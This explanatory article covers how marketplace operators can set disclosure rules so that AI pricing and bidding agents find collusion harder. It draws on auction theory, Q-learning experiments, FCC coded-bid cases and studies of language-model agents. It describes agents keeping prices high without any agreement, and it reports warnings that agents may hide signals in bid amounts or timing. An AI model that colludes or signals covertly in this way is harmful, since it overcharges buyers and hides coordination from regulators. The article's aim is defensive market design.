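# Designing information disclosure rules in agent marketplaces to make collusion harder

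## What collusion needs and what a marketplace can reveal

An agent marketplace is a venue where AI agents buy, sell, bid or negotiate on behalf of people or firms (their principals). The venue's operator decides whether participants see rivals' bids, past prices, the names of other bidders and how much buyers want to buy. Each of these decisions is a disclosure rule. Auction theorists, who mostly had human bidders in mind, have long held that disclosure rules affect whether sellers can collude to keep prices high instead of competing.

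Suppose a hospital group buys 10,000 boxes of gloves every morning through such a marketplace. Five suppliers make identical gloves at a cost of $4 a box, and each has an agent that submits one price before eight o'clock. The lowest price takes the day's order, and agents that tie for lowest split it equally. The hospitals will pay up to $6. If all five agents ask $6, they share a profit of $20,000 a day. But any one of them could ask $5.99 and take nearly all of that profit. The others could respond with $5.98, and so on down to about $4, where almost no profit is left.

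That last price is the competitive benchmark, the one-shot Nash equilibrium, at which no participant gains by changing its price alone. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), reports that research on algorithmic collusion measures prices against this benchmark. The benchmark equals cost here only because the gloves and the suppliers are identical. Where products differ, it is above cost, so a sizeable margin alone is not a sign of collusion.

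Markets with some of these features already exist. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software, now lets companies give agents a budget and rules for which purchases need human approval, as Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*. Agents also negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

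If five sales managers met and agreed to charge $6, they would be fixing prices, which US law has banned for well over a century, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). Software can help this kind of cartel. Bichler and colleagues cite British poster retailers who used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon. In tacit collusion, the harder case, each seller keeps its price up without any agreement because it expects retaliation if it competes more aggressively. Most jurisdictions allow tacit collusion, so a marketplace operator has good reason to make it difficult.

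### What the five suppliers would need

Suppliers first need a shared understanding of the price. In the glove market, $6 is an obvious candidate if every supplier knows the hospitals' limit. The choice is less obvious if costs differ or some gloves are better than others. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, acknowledges that theory can describe which collusive outcomes would last but explains little about how an industry arrives at one. Still, complexity doesn't always prevent collusion. The International Competition Network's *Recommended Practices for Merger Analysis* (2025), written for competition authorities, warns that firms with many different products can use simple pricing rules, and that similar pricing algorithms or AI tools may make coordination easier.

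Colluding sellers also need monitoring, which means some way to notice cheating. This depends on what sellers can work out, which may be much more than the operator publishes. If the hospitals buy exactly 10,000 boxes every day, a supplier that asked $6 and received no order knows at once that somebody undercut it, even if the operator hides every bid.

Colluding sellers also need enforcement, meaning a response that makes cheating unprofitable. Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions: the cheat must lose enough, and the others must find it in their interest to retaliate when the time comes. Returning permanently to $4 easily meets the second condition, because a seller can do no better than ask $4 once everyone else does. Harsher responses include a temporary price war below the normal level and an attack on the cheat alone. In the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, shipping companies allegedly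 chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival's vessels. Such an attack requires knowing who the rival is, so an operator that hides names prevents it but not a general price war.

Competition authorities look for the same conditions. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), have a chapter on coordination that covers how firms reach terms and then how they monitor and deter deviations.

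### How much the future has to matter

Cheating pays today and retaliation hurts later, so everything turns on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to profit one period later. Take n equal sellers who split the monopoly profit π, see any cheating one period later, and respond by competing forever. A seller that sticks to the high price earns

(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

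A seller that undercuts by a cent earns almost all of π once, and then nothing. Sticking to the price is worthwhile if π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. If δ is 0.7, each of the five glove suppliers values continued collusion at $4,000 / 0.3, or about $13,300, so it would prefer to cut its price and take the $20,000. With only two suppliers and the same δ, each would value continued collusion at about $33,300 and keep its price unchanged. The threshold does not depend on the size of the market.

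Taken literally, the formula implies that if δ reflects only interest, five sellers in a market that meets every day can collude at any interest rate up to 25% *per day*. At 10% a year, the condition would hold for several thousand sellers. Nobody worries about cartels that large, so a lack of patience is probably not what prevents collusion in a fast marketplace. Collusion depends more on whether the other assumptions hold: that all sellers know the price, that they see cheating after one day, and that they will face the same rivals tomorrow.

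Ivaldi and colleagues relax several of these assumptions for the two-seller case. If each future period carries a 50% chance that an outsider enters and sells at cost, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because the sellers have less collusive profit left to lose. Slower detection and less frequent auctions also raise it. They use the effect of auction frequency to explain why the US government buys vaccines in bulk. A bigger order makes undercutting more tempting, and the long wait until the next one delays retaliation.

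Uncertain demand matters most for disclosure. Suppose the hospitals skip some days at random and each of two suppliers sees only its own sales. A supplier that gets no order cannot tell whether its rival undercut it or the hospitals bought nothing. If the suppliers ignored such days, each could undercut the other undetected, so to sustain collusion they must start a price war after every day without an order, even if neither undercut. If the hospitals skip one day in five, the minimum δ that sustains collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If they skip half of all days, no δ below 1 is enough. An operator that announces when there were no orders would remove this obstacle to collusion, because the suppliers could then tell a skipped day from an undercut.

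### What the operator can show or hide

The table lists the main choices, with the use that colluding suppliers could make of each piece of information.

| Information | Who might see it | Use to colluding sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Live bids | All bidders and the buyer, or the operator alone until the close | Spotting an undercut in time to answer it the same morning |
| Results: the winner and the price | The public, all bidders, or only the buyer and the winner | Checking that the price held |
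| Losing bids | Rivals after the close, the buyer, or the operator alone | Checking who kept to the price and lost |
| Identities | Rivals may get names, lasting pseudonyms or nothing; the buyer normally learns who won | Aiming retaliation at the cheat |
| Price feeds | Anyone with access, at once or late, seller by seller or as an average | Watching prices between auctions |
| Demand data | The buyer and the operator, and sellers if either shares it | Telling a slow day from an undercut, and finding the most profitable price |
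| Private quotes | The two parties, plus the operator if it carries the messages | Little, unless a quote leaks to rivals |

Regulators could see any of this, live or on request, as long as the operator keeps the records and can read them. The operator can therefore hide losing bids from rival suppliers while keeping them for an investigator. Deciding what to show buyers is harder. The hospitals have good reason to want the losing bids, which help them judge the winner's price, but a buyer can pass on what it knows, and often will when bargaining, for example by telling a supplier "your competitor offered me $5.20".

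### How the price comes about

The information a marketplace can disclose depends on its format. Auction theorists usually describe one seller offering an item to several buyers. In procurement, several sellers compete for one buyer, and the lowest offer wins.

- In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The glove market is the procurement version: the lowest offer wins and the supplier receives what it asked. Bidders want to know how rivals bid, because asking far less than the next supplier wastes money.
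- In a second-price auction the bids are also sealed and the highest bidder wins, but it pays the second-highest bid. For gloves, the supplier with the lowest offer would receive the second-lowest offer. A bidder in a single such auction does best by bidding what the item is worth to it (or, for gloves, its true cost), whatever it believes about the others.
- In an ascending auction, bids rise openly until one bidder is left. In procurement the price falls openly instead. Disclosure is built into the format, although the operator can still choose whether bidders see names or just the current price.
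- With posted prices, each seller names a price and buyers take it or leave it, as in an online shop. Rivals can generally look the price up.
- In bargaining, a buyer and a seller exchange offers until they agree or give up. Nobody else sees the offers unless someone reveals them.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Most research on algorithmic collusion uses posted prices and Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action. The program stores its estimates in a table, with a row for each situation it can recognise (a "state") and a column for each price it can charge. After charging price *a* in state *s*, it revises one cell:

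new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit now + δ × best Q in the next state].

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally it picks one at random to test it. The designers usually phase out these random picks gradually.

Disclosing past bids can keep a glove supplier's program from undercutting its rivals. Let δ be 0.95 and let the state be yesterday's five bids. If everyone keeps asking $6, the estimate for $6 settles at $4,000 / 0.05, or $80,000. Undercutting earns nearly $20,000 today, but tomorrow's state then contains a low bid. If rivals tend to bid low after that, the best estimate in the new state might be only $40,000. The estimate for undercutting is then about 20,000 + 0.95 × 40,000 = $58,000, so the program stays at $6. Without the record of past bids, every program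 is in the same state tomorrow whatever happened today. The estimate for undercutting rises to about 20,000 + 0.95 × 80,000 = $96,000, and the program cuts its price.

This research starts with Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two Q-learning sellers of differentiated products, each choosing among 15 prices based on both sellers' prices in the previous period (225 possible combinations), and ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They measured profit gain on a scale from 0% at the competitive benchmark to 100% at the monopoly profit. Two sellers reached about 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate.

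They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both prices climbed back, typically within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the profits of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, they priced close to the competitive benchmark, and when δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain shrank to 16%. These results fit the textbook account and make a good case for hiding past prices. Calvano and colleagues had assumed that sellers see all of one another's prices. They considered this reasonable for many online marketplaces because Amazon's data interface lets sellers look up those prices.

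The programs may not actually be punishing each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs in the same environment and got the same high prices and the same dip after a forced cut. But when they forced a program to *raise* its price, the rival's price dropped just as it had after a cut. They also computed the best possible response to each trained partner, allowing for deviations that last many periods, and found that it would raise profit by 17.5% on average. Cheating would therefore be profitable, but the programs had stopped experimenting before they learned how to do it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), using terms from later work by Calvano and co-authors, calls collusion "genuine" when reward and punishment keep prices high and "spurious" when the algorithms have merely failed to find the profitable undercut.

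Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both programs went even lower before recovering, which they thought a system simply drifting back to rest would not do. The 17.5% seems more telling, since a punishment that leaves the best deviation profitable does not deter it. Whether programs punish matters for disclosure because a rule that hides price cuts to prevent punishment may achieve little if no program is punishing. The results on hiding prices are mixed. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Lambin in which Q-learning programs with no state still priced high. Eschenbaum and co-authors, whose experiment Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe, found that programs that saw only their own last price colluded more reliably with unfamiliar partners.

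It is also unclear how well results from Q-learning apply to real sellers. In one typical setting, the programs of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods to settle down, which is over 2,300 years for a daily glove auction. Training in a simulator first helps only somewhat. When the researchers re-matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell to about 20% before further learning partly restored it. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning for pricing, and think a realistic agent often learns only the profit from the price it charged. They do report field evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose 28% in local two-station markets once both stations had adopted pricing software, but did not change in local monopolies.

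### Agents that read

A language-model agent chooses its actions by prompting a large language model. The prompt contains the principal's instructions, the market's rules and whatever the operator discloses, and the model's reply contains the bid. The agent has no table to fill, so it can bid sensibly from the start, using what the model learned in training about auctions, price wars and, presumably, cartels. In experiments, such agents have also priced above the competitive benchmark.

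The two kinds of agent use information differently. A Q-learning program can use only what its designer built into the state or the profit calculation, so it will ignore the published names of losing bidders unless somebody rewrites it. A language-model agent can take in a name, a delivery note or a remark attached to a quote, and may infer from a missing order that a rival undercut it. An operator therefore has to consider free text as well as data fields. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider it plausible that AI assistants will negotiate at higher and higher frequency, as trading algorithms already do in equity markets. If the assistants can see one another's prices, they could then retaliate within seconds of an undercut, and a glove supplier that cheated would no longer have a one-day head start.

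## Open bidding and sealed bids

In an open auction, bidders see rivals' bids while they can still change their own, which they cannot do in a sealed auction. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, argued that a cartel, a group of bidders who agree beforehand which of them should win, is stable in an open ascending auction but not in a sealed first-price auction. This may help to explain why so many sellers ask for sealed bids. The argument applies even to a single auction, where the cartel has no later sale in which to punish a cheat.

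### Three dealers and a scanner

Suppose a hospital sells a used scanner and will accept no less than $20,000. Dealer A values it at $100,000, B at $80,000 and C at $60,000, and they know one another's values. If they compete in an ascending auction, B drops out at $80,000 and A wins at about that price. If they form a ring, A wins at $20,000 and the ring has $60,000 to share. (These dealers are buying, so their ring keeps the price low, not high.)

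B's reward for cheating depends on the format:

- **Ascending auction.** B bids $21,000. A sees the bid and outbids it, and will go on doing so up to $100,000. B gives up at $80,000 with nothing, and has probably lost its share of the $60,000.
- **Second-price auction.** A submits a sealed bid of $100,000 and the others stay out, so A pays the minimum. To win, B would have to bid more than $100,000 and then pay $100,000 for a scanner it values at $80,000. A lower bid from B would only raise A's price.
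- **First-price auction.** A pays whatever it bids, so it has to bid about $20,000 for the ring to save anything. B bids $21,000, wins and earns $59,000. C could do the same and earn $39,000. A finds out when the auction is over.

Paying B and C to stay out does not work either. If A bids $20,000, B wants about $60,000 and C wants about $40,000, but the ring has saved only $60,000. A higher bid reduces both the payments they want and the ring's saving. At $70,000, C no longer has a reason to cheat, but B still wants $10,000, which is everything the ring has saved. No bid leaves A better off than it would be if the three competed.

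Sealing bids is not enough to break up rings, since second-price auctions are sealed too. A ring is safe wherever its chosen winner can bid up to its full value without having to pay that much. An operator that wants sealed bids to break up rings must also make winners pay their own bids, as in a first-price auction, and accept that a bidder who misjudges rivals' bids will sometimes lose to one who values the item less. Marshall and Marx (2006) show in *Bidder collusion* that a ring that cannot control its members' bids can end all internal competition at a second-price auction but not at a first-price one.

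Repetition weakens the protection. Sealed bids stop the glove suppliers from answering a cheat the same morning, but not from answering the next day.

### Which details of an open auction help a ring

The operator of an ascending auction may publish the names of everyone who has registered, only a list of bidder numbers, or nothing. It may also show or hide the current leader's number. In *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (2009), Marshall and Marx worked out how much these details affect collusion.

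Their argument depends on how the ring shares its gains. In many prosecuted rings, only the winner paid the others. Under a standard rule, the winner hands over the difference between the second-highest value in the ring and the price it paid, so A would pay $60,000 into a common pot. A therefore has a reason to register a second time under a number the ring doesn't know, because it owes nothing if that number wins. B can do the same by falsely telling the ring that it has the highest value. The others then stay out, and B buys the scanner for $20,000 through its hidden number.

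Nobody will trust such a ring unless its members can detect hidden bids. The table shows when a ring that collects only from winners can still capture the whole gain from collusion, assuming the operator announces the winning bid.

| What the operator reveals about registration | Ascending, leader's number shown | Ascending, leader's number hidden | Second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
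| Numbers only | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Nothing | Yes | No | No |

The exception to "Usually not" is that the ring succeeds if every bidder belongs to it, or if all the outsiders credibly say which numbers are theirs, because any unclaimed number then reveals a cheat. In the first column, the ring doesn't need to know who has registered, because its members keep bidding, up to their own values, whenever a number that none of them has claimed is in the lead. If B secretly bids under a second number, A bids against it, and B gains nothing.

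So an operator can run an ascending auction in which all bidders see the price rise, and still withhold the information a ring needs. But it has to hide two things at once, and bidders may work out what it hides. In an early auction of radio licences, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) meant to conceal which bidder had which number. Marshall and Marx recount that bidders watched who went in and out of the bidding booths and matched this with when bids appeared.

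The result also depends on the ring being unable to make losing members pay. A ring that can collect from losers as well as winners captures the full gain in every cell of the table. Marshall and Marx expect hiding information to have little effect on large international cartels, such as the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, whose members deal with each other constantly and on many matters. They expect it to have more effect on a ring that forms for one sale and settles up afterwards. Disputes over money can break up such rings. At a US government timber auction in 1985, three companies agreed that one of them would win and share the logs. The winner kept the logs, and the head of one of the cheated companies became the government's main witness.

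### Do people behave this way?

Hinloopen and Onderstal (2010), in a paper also called *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, tested Robinson's prediction with 84 students in Amsterdam. The students bid in fixed groups of three for 40 rounds, for an item worth 10 points to each of them. Some groups used an ascending auction and others a sealed first-price one. In half of the treatments, a group could vote before each round to form a cartel. If all three agreed, the computer picked a designated winner, who paid the other two 2.5 points each. The other two could still bid.

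In the ascending auction, 87% of votes favored forming a cartel, compared with 91% in the sealed one. The members who were supposed to stay out cheated 18% of the time in the ascending auction and 34% in the sealed one. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven and eight groups to compare, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The rewards for cheating fit the theory closely. When somebody cheated in the sealed auction, a cheat won 69% of the time, at an average price of 5.3. In the ascending auction, a cheat won only 16% of the time and paid 8.5, because the chosen winner bid against them. Cheats therefore made about 3.2 points of profit per round with cheating in the sealed auction and 0.2 in the ascending one. Chosen winners in the sealed auction often bid above zero, apparently as a precaution against cheating. Cartels in which nobody cheated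 paid an average of 2.4 points in the sealed auction and 0.1 in the ascending one.

When bidders could not form a cartel, however, 54% of winning bids in the sealed auction were below the competitive level of 9, compared with 26% in the ascending auction. The average price did not differ significantly between the formats, so this isn't good evidence that sealed bids encourage tacit collusion. But it gives an operator no reason to expect sealed bids to prevent tacit collusion, which is the more likely problem among agents that never discuss a deal.

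Other experiments give Robinson's argument less support. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, people bidding in one-off auctions could talk to and pay each other but could not make binding promises. Over 70% of the items sold for about the minimum price, with similar results in first-price and second-price auctions. By Robinson's logic, the first-price rings should have collapsed. Presumably many people keep their word even when breaking it would be more profitable. It is an open question whether an agent instructed to maximise its principal's profit would do the same, and a sealed first-price auction may work better against agents more willing to break their word.

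### Messages in the bids

Bidders can collude more easily when a marketplace sells many items at once, because they can divide the items among themselves. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) illustrates this with two identical items and two bidders. Each bidder values the items equally, at between $0 and $100 apiece, and does not know the other's value. The price rises from zero until the bidders together want no more than two items. A bidder that values each item at $70 can settle for one immediately and earn $70. If it holds out for both, it must wait for the price to reach the rival's limit, and its expected profit is only $49. Both bidders therefore settle immediately, and the seller gets nothing. In a sealed-bid version, the bidders may either split the items this way or compete fully.

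Real licences differ, so bidders must first work out who gets which. The FCC's auction of August 1996 to January 1997 had 153 registered bidders and offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 local markets. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids, and after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions, so the last three digits made little difference to the price. Each market had a number of up to three digits, which could fit in those last digits.

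Two telephone companies, USWest and McLeod, were bidding against each other for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378, a figure ending in Rochester's market number, for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's $287,000 had been the high bid since round 24. McLeod had to pay $345,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester, and USWest won it.

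Bidders could also signal without putting a code in the digits of a bid. NorthCoast and NextWave were contesting Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for about a hundred rounds. The bid ended in NorthCoast's usual signature digits, which didn't refer to Canton, but NextWave had little trouble understanding it. NextWave paid another $256,000 to recover Harrisburg and gave up Canton.

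Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for such episodes, using a program and then their own judgement. They counted 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 with coded digits and 14 without. In about half of each kind, the retaliating bidder soon won the licence it wanted. Only six bidders retaliated regularly, but those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population covered.

The cost to the government is harder to estimate. Licences won through successful retaliation sold for only $12 million to $18 million less in total than predicted, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz think this misses most of the damage, since a bidder retaliates only when a rival has not already backed off. They therefore compared what the six bidders paid for all their licences with what others paid. On the two blocks open to large companies, after adjusting for the type of market,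 the six paid about $3.06 per person covered and the others $4.41. On the block reserved for small firms, where competition was stiffer, the six paid $1.23 and the others $1.47.

These gaps are suggestive, but the six may have been shrewder or less eager than the rest. The adjustment does allow for Sprint, which paid far more than anyone else and accounts for much of the raw difference. *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, by Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, provides some laboratory support. In its experiments, bidders in repeated ascending auctions for several items often colluded without communicating.

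The FCC fined one bidder, Mercury, $650,000 for 13 coded bids, then dropped the fine because it had not given sufficient notice, according to *Collusive Bidding Lessons from the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, a set of slides. The FCC also introduced "click-box" bidding, in which bidders choose only how many fixed steps to add to the price. This removes the spare digits but would not have stopped NorthCoast. AT&T seems to have switched on its own from a coded bid early in the auction to retaliation without codes later. In some later auctions, the FCC also hid who had made each bid.

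### Visible supply in India's farm auctions

Das, Sarkar and Jadhav (2026), in *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency*, make the related claim that supply information helps traders collude on e-NAM, the Indian government's online market for farm produce. Traders bid openly for lots of vegetables, and the highest bidder pays its own bid unless the seller rejects it and offers the lot again later. The traders can see how much produce has arrived and sold over the past few days, and have a fair idea of what the season will bring. A trader who knows that more aubergines are coming tomorrow can let a rival have today's at a low price and wait for the next lot.

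The mechanism is plausible, and the markets look vulnerable. In the two West Bengal markets that Das and colleagues studied, lots of eight types of vegetable attracted between one and seven bids each, typically two or three. But they use "code bidding" to mean that traders keep their bids close to a recent average, so that the lots end up divided among them, not that traders send messages in the digits of their bids. They do not establish that traders can see this average.

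Their main evidence is that the average bid tended to exceed the second-highest bid for seven of the eight vegetables. With so few bids, this can happen without collusion. One sample of bitter gourd contains two bids, 3,400 and 3,500 rupees, so the second-highest bid is also the lowest and the average must exceed it. Das and colleagues acknowledge that small samples could produce the pattern mechanically, although elsewhere they call it very strong support.

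They also found that the quantity arriving had almost no effect on the most common price of the day, and took this to mean that colluding traders were ignoring supply. But their regression controlled for the day's lowest and highest prices. If a glut lowers all three prices together, such a regression would show little effect of quantity even if traders were responding to supply. In a separate analysis, larger supplies were associated with falling prices.

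A convincing test would need the losing bids, which e-NAM does not publish, and a comparison with similar markets where traders cannot see supply. The study has neither, so it does not establish that the supply data caused buyers to collude, but it does give an operator reason to worry about showing such data to a handful of regular buyers.

### Bidders that answer at once

Replacing the dealers with AI agents changes little in Robinson's ascending auction, where A could already answer B in time. The change matters more when an auction ends at a fixed moment. A human dealer may miss a bid that arrives two seconds before the close, so a cheat has some hope of winning at a low price, much as in a sealed auction. An agent is less likely to miss it. Some auctioneers announce that bidding is about to stop and allow a short pause for further bids, as Marshall and Marx assume in their model. The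 pause guarantees that the ring can respond.

Frequent auctions also weaken the protection that sealed bids provide. If the marketplace split the daily glove order into sealed auctions held every minute, a cheat would make about $14 before its rivals could react, instead of nearly $20,000. The rivals could retaliate almost as quickly as if they saw live bids. An operator that relies on sealed bids should therefore hold fewer, larger auctions, as the US government does with vaccines.

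Some evidence suggests that language-model agents exploit repetition in this way. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) had several language models bid in repeated Dutch auctions, where the platform changed the payout on offer step by step until an agent accepted it. The first acceptance ends a Dutch auction, so bidders cannot punish a cheat until the next one. A ring in a single sale should therefore be as fragile as in a sealed first-price auction. The agents could not communicate, yet in small auctions they kept payouts above the competitive level. Some converged on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited patiently, roughly as the incentives in Tolety's model would suggest. With more bidders, the agents competed. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) found a similar result with simpler programs, Q-learning bidders that settled on low bids in first-price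 auctions.

Tolety concludes that changing the structure of the market can do more to prevent collusion than limiting the agents' capabilities. For an operator, attracting a few more bidders probably matters more than choosing between open and sealed bids. Cramton and Schwartz drew a similar lesson from the spectrum auction, where the signalling bidders gained least on the block with the most competition.

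### Any digit can be a signal

USWest's code worked because McLeod's staff noticed that 378 was the number for Rochester. A language-model agent that receives the full list of bids and market numbers could make the connection without help, and could also look for meaning in details that people would overlook. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents may hide signals in the amounts or timing of their bids. It cites an experiment in which agents using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, developed simple signalling patterns in repeated two-player games. Continuous markets give agents the most opportunity to signal. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) points out that buyers and sellers who can bid at any time and see each other's bids can use prices as signals, though their bidding can also help expose them.

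Tolety's agents coordinated on when to accept, which falls short of inventing a code. If agents do invent one, it may be harder for investigators to detect than the codes bidders used in FCC auctions. Cramton and Schwartz found those coded bids easier to detect than plain retaliation because the market numbers were visible in the bids.

Coarser prices help only a little. If glove suppliers had to bid in steps of ten cents between $4 and $6, each could still choose among 21 prices every morning, which is enough to send a message such as "tomorrow is my turn". Signalling is also less risky in the glove auction than it was for USWest, which might have had to buy a licence in Waterloo. A supplier that has already decided to lose today can signal without risk by asking any price above the expected winner's. But the other suppliers see the message only if the operator publishes the losing bids.

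## What bidders are told after an auction closes

Sealed bids stop rivals from reacting before an auction closes, but the operator still has to decide what to announce afterwards. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a sealed tender is an ideal way to catch price-cutters if the buyer opens the bids in public and names each bidder. Public buyers often do this to show that officials have not favoured a friend. If the hospitals did it, a glove supplier that asked $6 and received no order would learn who had undercut it and by how much, so nobody in a cartel could cut its price in secret.

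An experiment by Dufwenberg and Gneezy, *Information Disclosure in Auctions* (2002), supports Stigler. In repeated first-price auctions, bids stayed further from the competitive level when bidders saw the losing bids than when they saw only the winning bid.

Some experiments with bidding programs have found the opposite. Bidders also need information to compete, because they have to work out what a different bid would have earned. The difficulty for an operator is that the same number can help bidders compete and help them collude.

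### The minimum bid to win

Advertising exchanges auction space on web pages in a fraction of a second. Between 2017 and 2019, they moved from second-price to first-price auctions. Advertisers could previously bid what an ad was worth to them, but doing so in a first-price auction meant overpaying. To help them adjust, Google and other exchanges began sending each bidder the minimum bid to win, which is the lowest bid that would have won the auction.

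*Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou, 2025) describes auctions for a single ad slot in which the winner learns the second-highest bid and the losers learn the highest. If three advertisers bid $5, $3 and $2, the first learns that $3 would have been enough, and the other two learn that they had to beat $5. The notices don't identify any bidder or disclose the $2 bid. Advertisers' programs use the notices to estimate how rivals bid and to decide how far below an ad's value to bid.

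### Why the notice made simple programs compete

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz tested the effect of telling Q-learning bidders the minimum bid to win in a first-price auction. The item was worth 1 to each of two programs, which chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. At first, the programs received only the news of whether they had won. They kept one estimate for each bid and no other record of earlier auctions. In 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, average revenue was 0.24 in the first-price auction and 0.95, the competitive benchmark, in the second-price auction. When the first-price bidders received the minimum bid to win and used it to revise all their estimates, their bids rose to about 0.9.

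The best-supported explanation for the low bids is that a winner in a first-price auction gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, while a winner in a second-price auction gains nothing by doing so. After a round of experimentation, first-price bidders therefore tend to meet again at a low bid. The low bids could not have come from punishment in the usual sense, because neither program could recall what the other had done. Nor did they arise because the programs stopped experimenting too soon. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the programs experiment at a constant low rate for 100 million auctions, they still spent most of their time at low bids, moving between several of them.

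Suppose both programs bid 0.3. They tie, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. One of them tries 0.4, wins every time and earns 0.6. The other earns nothing at 0.3, so it tries different bids and eventually settles on 0.4 as well. They tie again, but each earns only 0.3 on average.

Without the notice, a program revises only the estimate for the bid it has just made. Its estimate for 0.4 falls as the ties continue, while its estimate for 0.3 still largely reflects the earlier period when both programs bid 0.3 and each earned 0.35. Eventually the estimate for 0.3 is the higher of the two, and the program bids 0.3 again. It will lose if its rival is still bidding 0.4, but both may by chance return to 0.3 at about the same time.

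With the notice, a program can make a counterfactual update, which means that it also revises the estimates for bids it did not make, using what they would have earned. Against a rival at 0.4, a bid of 0.3 would have earned nothing, 0.4 earns 0.3 on average, and 0.45 would have earned 0.55. For every possible bid *b*, the program calculates

new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × [what b would have earned + δ × best Q].

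The term δ × best Q is the same for every bid, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Over time, the ranking comes to depend only on what each bid would have earned against the rival's recent bids. The program therefore moves to 0.45, its rival follows, and the bids climb to about 0.9, where raising to 0.95 would earn no more than the tie does.

The notice therefore makes this kind of program shortsighted. However much weight the program gives to the future, its estimate of a low bid's value never includes the possibility that its rival will return to a low bid too.

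### Some programs compete without it

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) reproduced the low bids but found that they depended on the programs' settings. Banchio and Skrzypacz had started every estimate higher than anything a program could earn, so that it would try every bid. When both programs' estimates started at zero and the programs kept experimenting, they reached the competitive benchmark. They also came close to it when δ was 0.25 instead of 0.99. None of these programs was told the minimum bid needed to win.

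Bidders using a different algorithm, Exp3, reached the benchmark quickly, again knowing only their own payoffs. Exp3 chooses bids at random and gradually favours the ones that have earned high profits. It divides the profit from each bid by the probability of having made that bid, so profit from a rarely made bid counts for more. On average, this gives the same estimates as counterfactual updates would, but Exp3 has to experiment to get them. A Q-learning bidder that faced Exp3 also reached the competitive level, though more slowly.

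Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study learners, such as Exp3, that almost never choose an action if some other action has nearly always done better. They prove that two such sellers competing on price will end up near the competitive price almost all the time. The result holds whether sellers see the whole market or only their own profits, so it doesn't depend on disclosure. It also holds if sellers have memory and run a separate copy of their algorithm for each recent history.

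The theorem does not cover Q-learning, because Q-learning takes future profit into account. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limit of their result, since smarter agents will be able to do the same. To predict how disclosure will affect its bidders, an operator therefore has to ask whether they consider future profit and whether the disclosed data helps them do so.

### When hiding bids raised revenue

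Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, found that an operator earned more by hiding rivals' bids in a simulation of the generalised second-price auction, which search engines use to sell ad slots. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next highest gets the second, and each pays the next bid below its own for every click. The three simulated advertisers valued a click at 3, 2 and 1. The top slot brought five clicks and the second brought two.

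The search engine earned 7.2 per auction when the programs saw everyone's previous bids and 8.76, or 22% more, when they saw only their own payoffs. Both figures were below the competitive benchmark of 10. Almost all of the difference came from the middle advertiser's bid, which is the price the top advertiser pays for each of its five clicks. That bid was 1.2 with disclosure and 1.51 without.

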